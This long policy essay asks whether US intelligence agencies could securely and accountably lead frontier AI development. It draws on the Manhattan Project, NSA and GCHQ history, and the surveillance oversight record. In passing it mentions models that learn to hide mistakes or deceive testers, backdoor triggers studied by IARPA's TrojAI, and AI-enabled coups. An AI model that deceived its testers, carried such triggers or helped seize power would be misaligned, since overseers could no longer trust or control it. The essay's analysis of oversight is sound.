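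Feynman used the line. The officer in charge asked for a few minutes to think, then told him to go ahead. Feynman explained how neutrons behave, why the staff had to keep batches apart, and which materials absorb neutrons. All of this was elementary at Los Alamos but new to his listeners. Once they understood the danger, they began redesigning the plant and could do much of the work themselves.

Feynman was known for his storytelling and was recalling events from three decades earlier, so he may have embellished the dialogue. But the danger was real. In 1958, workers at an Oak Ridge plant accidentally let enriched uranium solution run into a drum, and the chain reaction exposed eight people to radiation.

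The danger at Oak Ridge arose without anyone breaking a rule or ignoring a warning. The workers who handled the uranium did not know enough to be worried, and nobody who did could see how they handled it. A visitor who knew the physics noticed the danger only after happening to walk past the container.

A defender of compartments can fairly reply that the officer took only a few minutes to make the necessary exception, before any disaster had happened. But Feynman had exact figures for how much uranium was safe. Nobody can calculate a safe amount of deception in an AI model, so an AI researcher would have a weaker case for the same exception.

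### Groves, Oppenheimer and the spies

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoirs that compartments were the heart of security. His rule was that each person should know everything the job required and nothing more. He also thought the rule made people more efficient, because scientists who knew about every interesting problem in the project would neglect their own work.

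Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax compartmentalization at Los Alamos. The laboratory sat behind fences on a remote plateau, censors read the mail, and staff could not tell their families what they were doing. But scientists with the right badge could attend a regular colloquium where colleagues described their progress and difficulties. Groves considered the colloquium a security risk but tolerated it.

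In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos found that its simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium from the project's reactors, because the material gave off too many stray neutrons. Within weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised much of the laboratory around a harder design, which used explosives to crush the plutonium inwards. It must have helped that many of the scientists already knew about each other's problems, though no one can prove that the colloquium made the change possible.

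The openness also left the project more exposed to spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived at Los Alamos in 1944, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the following year. He did not confess until January 1950, after the Soviets had tested a close copy. Another physicist, Theodore Hall, independently passed on information about the same design. Stricter compartments might have limited what Hall could learn, but they would have done less to stop Fuchs, whose job was to work on the design he gave away.

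Compartments did not keep spies out of Oak Ridge either. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the US Army, worked there as a health officer. He checked radiation levels to keep workers safe, so he could move around the site much more freely than most of them. An AI project would have the same problem with its safety staff, because their need to look for faults everywhere would make them the people a foreign service would most like to recruit.

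### Closed outside, open within

Some AI safety work fits easily inside a compartment. A team that tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack only needs to send it requests and read the answers. Researchers can develop many new safety methods on small or public models, without access to the project's secrets.

To study a model's inner workings, researchers have to record huge numbers of internal signals while the model runs, which conflicts with strict limits on how much data may leave the machine. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, and others expected severe harm. A secure room next to the model would solve part of the problem, since researchers could analyse the signals there and take only their conclusions out.

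Other tasks need broad access. Someone tracing a fault to its cause has to compare the model's behaviour with its training data, the rewards it received in training, and earlier versions of the model. Searching for hidden loyalties requires much the same material. Whoever decides whether the next training run is safe should see every team's reports of problems together, because several small oddities may have one cause.

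A project could give this access to a small group. If 50 people could see across every compartment, the chance that one of them leaks within ten years would be between 0.2 and 12 percent under the exposure formula. That risk may be acceptable, although a single leak from this group could reveal almost everything. Giving the group this access would also violate RAND's highest standard for protecting ideas, which keeps staff in the top compartments from working in any others. A project that fully met that standard would have no one who could do what Segrè did.

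But a project does not have to apply the highest standard to everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an organisation could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. In this modern version of Los Alamos, the weights would stay on isolated machines, and spies outside would face guards, vetting and shielded rooms, but cleared researchers could talk about most of their work. This is probably the better arrangement for a project that cares about safety, because strict control of the weights hinders safety research much less than strict control of conversation.

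Aschenbrenner would object that ideas are what China most wants. If he is right, open discussion inside the project puts its most valuable secrets at risk. As a compromise, the project could restrict the details of training methods but let safety findings circulate among all cleared staff by default. A researcher can usually keep the full training recipe secret while reporting that a certain kind of reward teaches models to hide mistakes. When a finding is hard to separate from the recipe, the project's leaders should not let a security officer decide whether to share it, because the officer will be blamed for a leak but not for a fault that nobody noticed.

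Hastings-Woodhouse suggests ways to share information inside a closed project. Separate teams would pursue different approaches to safety, meet regularly to compare results, and merge if one approach looked promising. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Anyone worried about safety could use a dissent channel, with a representative to help them stay anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve the concern as well as record it.

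The regular meetings may matter more than the reports. Staff can report a danger to their superiors only after someone has recognised it, and at Oak Ridge nobody had anything to report. In a meeting, the person who knows the data can hear the testers describe something odd.

The project's own AI systems would complicate this. Employees at one lab told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI was writing as much as half of the lab's code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal one compartment's secrets to a user in another. Giving each compartment its own assistant would reduce that risk, but the assistants, like the staff, would then miss faults that arise between compartments.

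The first serious leak could also lead the project to abandon its internal openness. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA announced that it would require two people to be present when an administrator moved sensitive data, and that it would cut the number of administrators by about 90 percent. Both were sensible responses to how he had taken the files. But if a safety researcher leaked, the easiest response would be to end the meetings that made the project open internally.

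## Do the agencies have the computing and AI expertise?

Even an AI project that guarded its secrets well would need people who can train a frontier model. In May 2026 Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the NSA the home of "our real computational brains", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He was arguing that the NSA should get early access to models that can hack, not that it should build them, and he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

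The NSA owes its reputation for technical expertise to mathematics, code-breaking and very large classified computers. Training a frontier model takes other skills. A team gathers and filters enormous amounts of text and other data, then runs many small experiments to choose a design, because mistakes in a full-size run cost too much. It spreads the main run over tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip can hold up all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. After the main run, the team uses feedback and rewards to train the model to follow instructions, write working software and refuse some requests.

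Engineers learn much of frontier AI development by doing it, and few organisations have done it at the current scale. A brilliant number theorist, or someone who has run a Top Secret data centre for twenty years, may know none of it.

### From Harvest to the Cray machines

The NSA needed computers early because it had too much to read. In the mid-1950s, listening posts around the world were sending it 37 tons of intercepts a month, according to an NSA history. The agency spent more than $3 million on a contract for NOMAD, a machine meant to expand computer memory enormously. NOMAD could not handle the growing volume, and the agency developed several special-purpose devices instead.

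The NSA's next big machine, Harvest, was a success. IBM delivered it in 1962 as a one-off code-breaking computer attached to IBM's Stretch supercomputer. According to an efficiency report from the 1960s, described by i360Gov, Harvest took 3 hours and 50 minutes to scan more than seven million messages of about 500 characters each for any of 7,000 words or phrases, a rate of about 250,000 characters a second. The computer experts who worked on the machine could not see what it found, and a black cloth hid the printer from everyone outside the agency.

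Harvest ran until 1976. According to Military Embedded Systems, the NSA took delivery of a Cray-1 that year and a Cray-2 in 1985. The agency also ran a Cray X-MP from 1983 to 1993. *The extraordinary versatility and efficiency of electronic computers*, a page about the agency's museum, calls the X-MP arguably the most powerful computer in the world.

Snyder (1977), in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry*, complained that public histories left out the code-breakers' contributions to computing because their agencies had to stay anonymous. According to Fox News' *Declassified govt report details decades of NSA computer spying*, an internal history that the NSA later declassified said the agency had "arguably been the largest single user of advanced computing machines in the world".

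The NSA was more a user of advanced computers than a builder of them. It knew what it wanted and could pay for machines that nobody else would have ordered, but IBM and Cray built the most famous ones. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent would be the NSA paying a company to train a model to its specifications. The NSA could also influence IBM and Cray because it was one of their most important customers, but it is not that important to the makers of AI chips.

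### Mathematicians and outside research

The NSA is often described as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, though it does not publish a headcount. NSA's *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024) calls the agency's research directorate the largest in-house research group in the intelligence community and says it employs computer scientists and engineers as well as mathematicians. The page promotes a podcast episode on how large language models could help the agency's two missions, so the directorate was studying them by 2024.

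Mathematicians can retrain, and many AI researchers began in mathematics or physics. They would probably be most useful in work close to theory, such as analysing a model's inner workings or the statistics of a test. Progress in training models depends much more on experiments, and a mathematician without thousands of chips to experiment on will fall behind a less gifted engineer who has them. In The Record's *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech* (2023), Gilbert Herrera, the head of the directorate, spoke of "beyond belief" leaps in AI, most of which companies had made.

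The intelligence community also pays outsiders to do research through IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Its director, Rick Muller, said in May 2025 that its next programme on AI and cybersecurity would focus on large language models (Edwards, 2025, *Rick Muller*). An earlier programme, TrojAI, funded teams to detect hidden triggers in trained models, such as a particular word or image that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave.

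TrojAI dealt with a real safety problem years before most officials had heard of it. But the funded teams did most of the technical work. IARPA's own staff practise defining problems and judging other people's solutions, which prepares them well for testing models but much less well for training them.

### GCHQ's secret lead in public-key cryptography

The best evidence that an intelligence agency can be years ahead of everyone else comes from Britain. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. If any two of an army's 1,000 units may need to talk privately, the army needs 499,500 keys and has to deliver them all safely.

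In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ wrote an internal paper showing that a sender and receiver could exchange encrypted messages without sharing a secret in advance. The receiver could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep another private for decrypting them. Ellis proved that such a system could exist but could not find a practical one, and his colleagues took more than three years to find one.

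Clifford Cocks was a young mathematician who had joined GCHQ about two months before he heard about the problem in late 1973. He solved it in an evening at home, where the security rules did not allow him to write anything down.

His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is extremely hard. The receiver multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, n. The sender turns the message into a number m, raises it to the power n, divides by n and sends the remainder, c:

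c = mⁿ mod n

If the primes are 5 and 7, n is 35. The message 2 becomes 18, the remainder when 2³⁵ is divided by 35. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out the power that reverses this step. Here it is 11, and dividing 18¹¹ by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. An eavesdropper who sees only 35 and 18 would have to find the primes first, which is easy for 35 but not for a product hundreds of digits long.

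In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line anyone can listen to. Researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who knew nothing of this work, soon arrived at the same ideas.

| Idea | Inside GCHQ | Outside | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published key can be safe | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost seven years |
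| A practical cipher based on prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About three and a half years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | More than two years |

GCHQ did not acknowledge any of this until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died and two decades after it had lost its lead.

A secret group can make a discovery and still lack the people who would see its uses. Outsiders made far more use of public-key cryptography than GCHQ did. It became the basis of secure shopping and banking on the internet, while there is no public evidence that GCHQ used it before outsiders rediscovered it. The method needed a lot of computing for the machines of the time, and an agency with couriers and an established system for delivering keys needed it less than two strangers on a network did.

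GCHQ also lost its lead without anyone stealing its work. Much of the case for locking down AI research rests on the assumption that China will catch up by stealing methods, but a rival with good researchers may find the same methods independently a few years later. Secrecy would then delay the rival, which could be valuable if the project used the time well.

Some secret leads have lasted longer. The NSA knew of a powerful code-breaking technique by the 1970s, when it helped shape the Data Encryption Standard, but academics did not publish it until around 1990. The public hears mainly about leads that have ended, so secret leads probably last longer than the known cases suggest.

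The larger weakness of the comparison with AI is that Cocks needed no equipment. He could work out the answer in his head because it was a piece of number theory. A researcher with a new idea for training a model has to test it on expensive chips, often many times, before anyone knows whether it works at full size. GCHQ's discovery is strong evidence of mathematical talent, but it doesn't show that such an agency could run those experiments.

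### Trailblazer and ThinThread

Training a frontier model is more like a large software project than a mathematical proof, and the NSA's best-documented large software project failed. Around 2000, communications were moving to the internet and mobile phones, and the agency's systems could not keep up. The NSA responded with Trailblazer, a programme to collect and analyse digital traffic from the global network.

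The defence department's inspector general audited the NSA's Trailblazer programme after a complaint to a hotline for reporting waste. According to the audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), Trailblazer started in fiscal year 2000 and was due to begin working in 2009. The NSA planned to build it in successive versions, largely from commercial technology, with contractors doing much of the work.

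A small team inside the NSA built ThinThread, a rival to Trailblazer, to do part of the same job. ThinThread cost about $3 million, according to its supporters. Press accounts put Trailblazer's cost at more than $1 billion, though the exact figure is secret. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 without getting the system it had planned.

The complaint alleged that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer and disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs. The auditors found that the agency was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the intelligence available to it. They also found that the NSA "may be developing a less capable" long-term system that would take longer and cost significantly more. Both findings appear in *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*, by POGO, the watchdog group that obtained the auditors'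 report.

In July 2001, an outside study from the National Center for Applied Technology recommended changes at the NSA. The same team returned that December and found that the agency had made some promising changes to its management and buying strategy, but the auditors were still finding serious problems three years later. Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked not to be named because they feared reprisals from management. If engineers on an AI project were that afraid, their managers would learn about technical mistakes late.

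The NSA contested much of the audit. Its director replied that the world's most advanced code-breaking experts had assessed the situation and that he was confident in what the agency had done. The auditors revised some findings and recommendations in response but kept their main conclusions. Heavy redactions prevent outsiders from judging every point.

ThinThread may not have been as complete or as cheap as its supporters say. In March 2002, before the agency deployed it, a technical assessment advised the team to write user and system documentation. A prototype that its inventors can run costs much less than a system that thousands of analysts can rely on, so comparing $3 million with $1 billion exaggerates the waste.

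Trailblazer is also two decades old, and big government software projects often fail under civilian departments too. The NSA has since become good at building large systems. The files that Edward Snowden took show that by 2013 it could search huge volumes of internet traffic. In 2011 it released Accumulo, a database for enormous collections of data, which outside organisations went on to use. Accumulo, however, followed a design that Google had published five years earlier.

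### Commercial models on classified networks

The agencies now get their frontier AI from companies. In the spring of 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, set up a task force to work out how to run commercial models from Silicon Valley safely on the most highly classified networks, rather than to train an alternative. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays reporting by Politico, a Cyber Command officer leads the group and the NSA's AI centre supplies most of the technical expertise.

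A model developer usually cannot put its product on a classified network by itself. Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the defence department's classified networks until the company's recent dispute with the department, according to Fortune (2026). Claude reached those networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the secure software platform, and Amazon, which ran the underlying cloud service.

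By May 2026 the agencies' classified networks were short of advanced chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report based on unnamed current and former officials, describes a secret request for $9 billion to buy more. The CIA and NSA could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified systems because they lacked the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips needed to run them. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for data centres with the power and liquid cooling these chips require.

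Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, though the administration was moving $800 million from elsewhere to buy computing sooner. Even with the money, the agencies would have had to wait a long time, because their classified cloud sits in separate buildings with stricter rules, and the companies that run it cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre. As a stopgap, the White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos, which can run on older chips. A White House spokesman dismissed the officials' accounts as "unverified claims".

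If the report is right, it is also very unlikely that an agency has a secret frontier model of its own. Training such a model takes far more computing than letting analysts use a finished one, and the agencies did not have enough of the right chips even for analysts' use.

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times in 2025 that the agency had "in-house capabilities" in AI. He mentioned its science directorate, CIA Labs and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies for the intelligence community, but gave no details of any model. The CIA has since opened an office to deal with companies, and the office has already worked with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, according to ExecutiveBiz (2026).

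Most of the announced projects adapt models to intelligence work. The NSA intercepts far more than its analysts can read, and its cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, hopes AI will pick out what matters. He told a conference that comparing scattered pieces of information can take days or weeks and that AI should make it much quicker (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). ExecutiveBiz reports that the CIA wants "AI coworkers" to help analysts draft and edit their judgments, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency is connecting its own chatbot to outside applications and intends to build AI agents.

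Connecting a model to secret databases without letting it show an analyst material from the wrong compartment takes skill. People will also always have to "double-, triple-check" that the model's use is lawful, says the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, according to Defense One. But a team can do all of this well without knowing how to train the model itself.

Testing requires more knowledge of the models themselves, and the agencies seem to have improved at it. A former official described the earlier "hand holding" to CyberScoop, saying that companies used to explain to the testers what they expected a model to do. This account comes from one unnamed person, and the NSA has published no results that would show whether its testers can now work without that help.

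A tester may also have to judge things other than hacking. The founder of the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems told CyberScoop that in 2019 the team consisted of himself and a few specialists in security and machine learning. It now has a much larger staff of technologists, with support from experts in psychology, linguistics and biological weapons. The NSA could supply the security specialists and probably the linguists, but it would have to find most of the others elsewhere.

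### How the budgets compare

The US government publishes the total it spends on intelligence but very little about how it divides the money. The total was about $106 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, and the administration requested about $115 billion for 2026. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is six to seven times the entire intelligence budget, including satellites and salaries, and the agencies' $9 billion chip request equals less than five days of it.

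The agencies could not match the companies' computing by moving money within their present budgets. Halving every other intelligence programme would free less than a tenth of what the four companies planned to spend.

Comparing the two totals does not show that an agency couldn't afford to train a frontier model. The $725 billion pays for far more than training, including ordinary cloud services and Amazon's warehouses, and any single training run costs a small fraction of it. Congress could also give a national project extra money, as it would have to whichever department led. Neither total measures skill, and an organisation with plenty of chips can still train a poor model.

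The NSA's best-known large data centre, which opened in Utah in the early 2010s, may hold extraordinary amounts of intercepted data. It was designed for about 65 megawatts of power, while the largest AI data centres now use several hundred. To train frontier models, an agency would have to build a much larger site or take over space in a company's data centre.

### Which roles the expertise supports

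On this evidence, the agencies have the skills to be demanding customers and good security advisers. They can probably test a model's hacking ability as well as anyone, if they have enough of the right chips to run it. Their record gives much less reason to think they can test a model's knowledge of biology or its tendency to deceive people. An agency acting as gatekeeper would have to weigh all of these risks against the benefits of releasing a model, so it would depend on other bodies for much of its judgment. No public evidence shows that any agency could train a frontier model with its current staff.

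An advocate could reply that a lead agency doesn't need the expertise at the start. The Army had very few nuclear physicists when it took over the atomic bomb project, and it brought more in from universities. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a competitive model within about two years, largely by hiring experienced people and buying a great many chips. With enough money, an agency could try the same.

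This is a fair reply, but it removes one reason for choosing an intelligence agency. If the experts have to come from outside, the Energy Department could recruit them too. Its laboratories have not trained a frontier model either, but they already run some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers, and their staff are used to running single calculations across thousands of chips.

The simplest way for an agency to get the experts would be to leave them at the companies and manage the contract. Harvest worked roughly this way, and contractors have run the nuclear weapons laboratories for decades. Hiring them directly would be much harder because of government pay and security clearances, which are slow and exclude most foreign researchers.

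Company staff may also object to the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Later, Anthropic itself refused the defence department's terms. An agency that depends on company staff can lose their help if they object to how it plans to use the model.

The agency would still need its own people to judge the contractor's work. If a company reports that a training run has gone badly and asks for another 20,000 chips, someone in the government has to know whether the request is reasonable or the company has made a mistake that more chips won't fix. During the Trailblazer programme, the NSA lacked either that kind of knowledge or the will to act on it, since specialists inside and outside the agency saw the trouble years before the programme ended. A lead agency would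 therefore need staff who had recently trained large models and had the authority to overrule both the contractor and the agency's managers. The NSA has not shown in public that it has such a group. Without one, it would hold the budget and the weights, but the company would make most of the decisions that matter for safety.

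## Who would check an AI project run by intelligence agencies?

If an intelligence agency led frontier AI development, it would make most of its decisions in secret, so customers, rival engineers and voters could not judge them. Only the few outsiders with legal access to classified programmes could do so.

### Who can see inside

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the widest view of the agencies' work. By law the agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they write the annual bill that authorises the agencies' spending. Training a frontier model costs so much that the committees would almost certainly know an agency was doing it. They would know less about how the model behaved, because most of what they learn comes from the agency itself.

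In extraordinary circumstances, the law lets the president restrict briefings on covert action further, to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. Building a model is not covert action, but the Bush administration used similarly small briefings after 2001 for a warrantless surveillance programme. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney after one of these briefings in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and so could not evaluate what he had heard. A senator briefed the same way about a training run would probably have the same difficulty.

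The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would have almost nothing to do with an AI project. Its eleven judges decide whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance, and no law gives them the job of ruling on training or releasing a model. They might have some authority over the training data if the NSA wanted to use messages it had collected under the court's supervision, because the court approves the rules for keeping and using Americans' information. It has no such authority over text from the public internet, or over most of what the NSA intercepts abroad under presidential order.

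Inspectors general are auditors inside the government who report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. The NSA has one, and so do the defence department and the intelligence community as a whole. Their remit would cover all of an AI project. But the defence secretary can block an audit that involves intelligence matters, though he must tell Congress, and the president can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the defence department's.

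An employee or contractor can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the committees. The definition covers serious abuses and breaches of the law but excludes differences of opinion about policy. A researcher who thinks a model has learned to deceive its testers may not have found an abuse or a broken law, and her manager could easily call her worry a difference of opinion. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back because Justice Department lawyers said it fell outside the definition. Reporting can also be risky. Prosecutors brought Espionage Act charges against one of the NSA officials who had complained about Trailblazer, though they later dropped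 those charges.

Ordinary courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff can show an injury. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency would intercept their messages, since the list of targets was secret. Reporters need a source willing to risk prison, and editors sometimes delay publication. The New York Times held its story on warrantless wiretapping for more than a year at the government's request before printing it in December 2005.

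### An oversight board with one member

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of 2001 to weigh counterterrorism against privacy. Its members can read classified files and publish their conclusions. The board should have five members and needs three to conduct official business, but it has only one, the Republican Beth Williams. She is the only member mentioned on the board's *Events and Press* page. Trump pushed out the three Democrats in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

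Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported their victory in May 2025, but an appeals court order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) suspended the ruling on 1 July. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the two men. Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reported that the case was still before the same court in November 2026, when their lawyer argued to a panel that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president.

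The board can still do some work. Williams has said that a policy adopted in October 2024, while the board had a quorum, lets its staff publish reports as long as one member remains. In April 2026 a staff report praised Section 702, the law that lets the NSA and FBI collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union dismissed the report as the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties. But the staff have also criticised the FBI, finding that its process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct its resources. The board has lost the disagreement among members that made its earlier reports persuasive. Its remit is also a poor fit for AI, since the board could examine a model used against terrorists but would have no clear authority over one that an agency was training for general use.

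### The record on surveillance

Surveillance provides the best evidence of how well these checks work, because many of the files are now public.

| Case | Who found the problem | After how long | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK, copying of international telegrams | Senate investigators and reporters, 1975 | 30 years | The NSA stopped, and Congress passed a surveillance law in 1978 |
| MINARET, a watch list that included Americans | The Justice Department, 1973 | About 6 years | The attorney general objected, and the NSA stopped |
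| Telephone records, searches that broke the court's rules | Justice Department lawyers, 2009 | More than 2 years | The court approved searches one by one for several months |
| Telephone records, the programme itself | Edward Snowden, through the press, 2013 | Almost 12 years | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| Internet collection that took in domestic messages | The government, which told the court in 2011 | About 3 years | The court required tighter rules |
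| CIA search of Senate investigators' computers | The CIA told the committee's leaders, and its inspector general investigated, 2014 | Days, then six months to confirm | The CIA's director apologised, and nobody was punished |

SHAMROCK began in 1945, when three telegraph companies agreed to give the government copies of messages entering and leaving the country. In its last years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. Under MINARET, the NSA searched its intercepts for the names of more than 1,000 Americans, including Martin Luther King and Muhammad Ali. An NSA historian called MINARET "disreputable if not outright illegal". Frank Church led the Senate committee that investigated both programs, and files released in 2013 show that the NSA had watched him too.

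The Church Committee led to Congress's permanent intelligence committees, created in 1976 and 1977, and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up the surveillance court. These reforms were designed closely around the abuses of the time. They required judges to approve wiretaps on people in the United States, so the court has little authority over technology used for anything else.

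In the telephone-records programme, the NSA collected details of most domestic calls, such as the numbers, time and length, but not what people said. It started in October 2001 without a court's approval, and the surveillance court began authorising it in May 2006. Under the court's central rule, analysts could search the records only with numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about one in nine, met that standard.

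The NSA had described this process to the court wrongly for more than two years. It explained that no single person at the agency had a complete technical understanding of how the system worked. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard "has never functioned effectively". In 2011 another judge, John Bates, reviewed a separate programme that collected internet traffic and complained that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme for the third time in less than three years.

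In both cases, the judge acted firmly after learning the facts, but learned them only because government lawyers had found and reported the errors. A court overseeing an AI project would rely on the agency's own description even more than it would for a database, because the builders of a neural network do not fully understand it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's high approval rate is weaker evidence of lax review than critics think. The court rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012. But Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, responded in 2013 that the court's review had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of the requests it handled over three months.

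Congress did no better with the telephone records. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so, because the programme was classified. After Snowden's leak three months later, Clapper apologised and said he had misunderstood the question.

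The privacy board then asked whether the programme worked, which neither the court nor the committees had done in public. In January 2014 it reported that it could not find one case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It also found, by a vote of three to two, that the law did not authorise the programme. The board could not have reached these findings much earlier because it had no members from 2008 until 2012.

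The CIA case came closest to a direct attack on oversight. Senate staff were studying the agency's secret detention and interrogation programme in a CIA building, using computers on a part of the network set aside for them. In January 2014 CIA officers searched that part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained an internal review. The inspector general found that five employees had gained improper access to the Senate's files, and that there was no basis for a CIA lawyer's report to the Justice Department accusing Senate staff of a crime. An accountability board later recommended no discipline. Investigators who had to examine a model on the project's own machines would face the same danger, because the agency could watch which tests they ran.

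### The case for internal lawyers

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, defends the system in his 2012 book *Power and Constraint*. He argues that lawyers, inspectors general, courts, Congress, reporters and activists together constrained the presidency more after 2001 than in any earlier war, even though each was weak alone. Goldsmith himself headed the Justice Department office that gives the executive its legal opinions, and in 2004 he concluded that part of the warrantless surveillance programme had no proper legal basis. He and other senior officials prepared to resign, and President Bush changed the programme.

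This is strong evidence that internal review can stop a president, but it also shows how secrecy weakens that review. For about the first year and a half, only one lawyer in the office had access to the programme, and he wrote the opinions that approved it. His errors came out after other lawyers had read the opinions.

After compliance problems in 2009, the NSA built a compliance staff of about 300 people by 2013. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, cites the privacy board staff's finding that more than 99 percent of targeting decisions under Section 702 followed the rules. The post also describes how an independent adviser to the surveillance court warned the judges of a risk to Americans' privacy in the screening of travellers. New limits followed, which the author thinks may go too far.

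FBI searches for Americans' information fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to the post. It says they have kept falling, but Nextgov puts the 2024 figure at 5,518, so the number rose in 2025. The FBI has admitted improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of 2021 and for people arrested in racial justice protests in 2020. In 2025 its director closed an office created to find such misuse, according to Nextgov.

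AI companies face much less formal inspection than the NSA. No inspector general can demand a company's training logs, and no committee of Congress receives regular classified briefings on its models. A 2025 California law makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The auditors promised under the White House accord will work for the companies. Companies do face a different kind of scrutiny, because anyone can test a model after release and staff can tell a rival or a reporter about bad practices without breaking secrecy laws.

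Two scholars doubt that the formal system can do what Goldsmith hopes. Amy Zegart of Stanford argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress has made its own oversight weak. Members win few votes by learning a subject they cannot discuss publicly, so most have little reason to spend years on it. House rules also normally limit how long members can serve on the intelligence committee, so they have to leave as they become useful. Other committees control much of the intelligence budget. These problems would be worse with AI, because a member would have to learn both how agencies work and how models are trained.

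In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015), Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security, argues that the NSA takes its legal rules seriously, and that its lawyers ask whether the agency is allowed to do something, but that often nobody has the job of asking whether it should. The telephone programme had rules, training and audits for years before anyone outside asked whether it caught terrorists.

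Her argument is the more worrying of the two for AI. No US law sets out when a model is too dangerous to train or how much evidence of deception should stop a release. A compliance office can check whether an analyst had grounds for a search, but it has no such standard for a training run, so a project could have a perfect compliance record and still produce a very unsafe model.

### When the secret is a powerful model

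The testing scheme of June 2026 adds little oversight of its own. The order published in the Federal Register assigns no task to inspectors general and requires no report to Congress, classified or unclassified. Hickok criticised the lack of a reporting requirement. The general laws still apply, so the committees can ask questions and the auditors can open an inquiry, but they may not know what to ask because the order sets no deadline for informing them.

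A secret model could also add much more to its owners' power than a secret database does. In 1975 Church warned that the NSA's technology "could be turned around on the American people". At the time, labour limited the danger. Reviewing 150,000 telegrams a month at one minute each takes 2,500 hours, which is full-time work for about sixteen people. A government that wanted to read a thousand times as many would have needed about 16,000. A language model could do most of that reading with a few operators.

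Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups goes further and argues that a leader who replaces officials and soldiers with AI removes the people who might refuse an order or tell others about it. Much of this reasoning is based on past coups, because nobody has yet used AI to take over a state.

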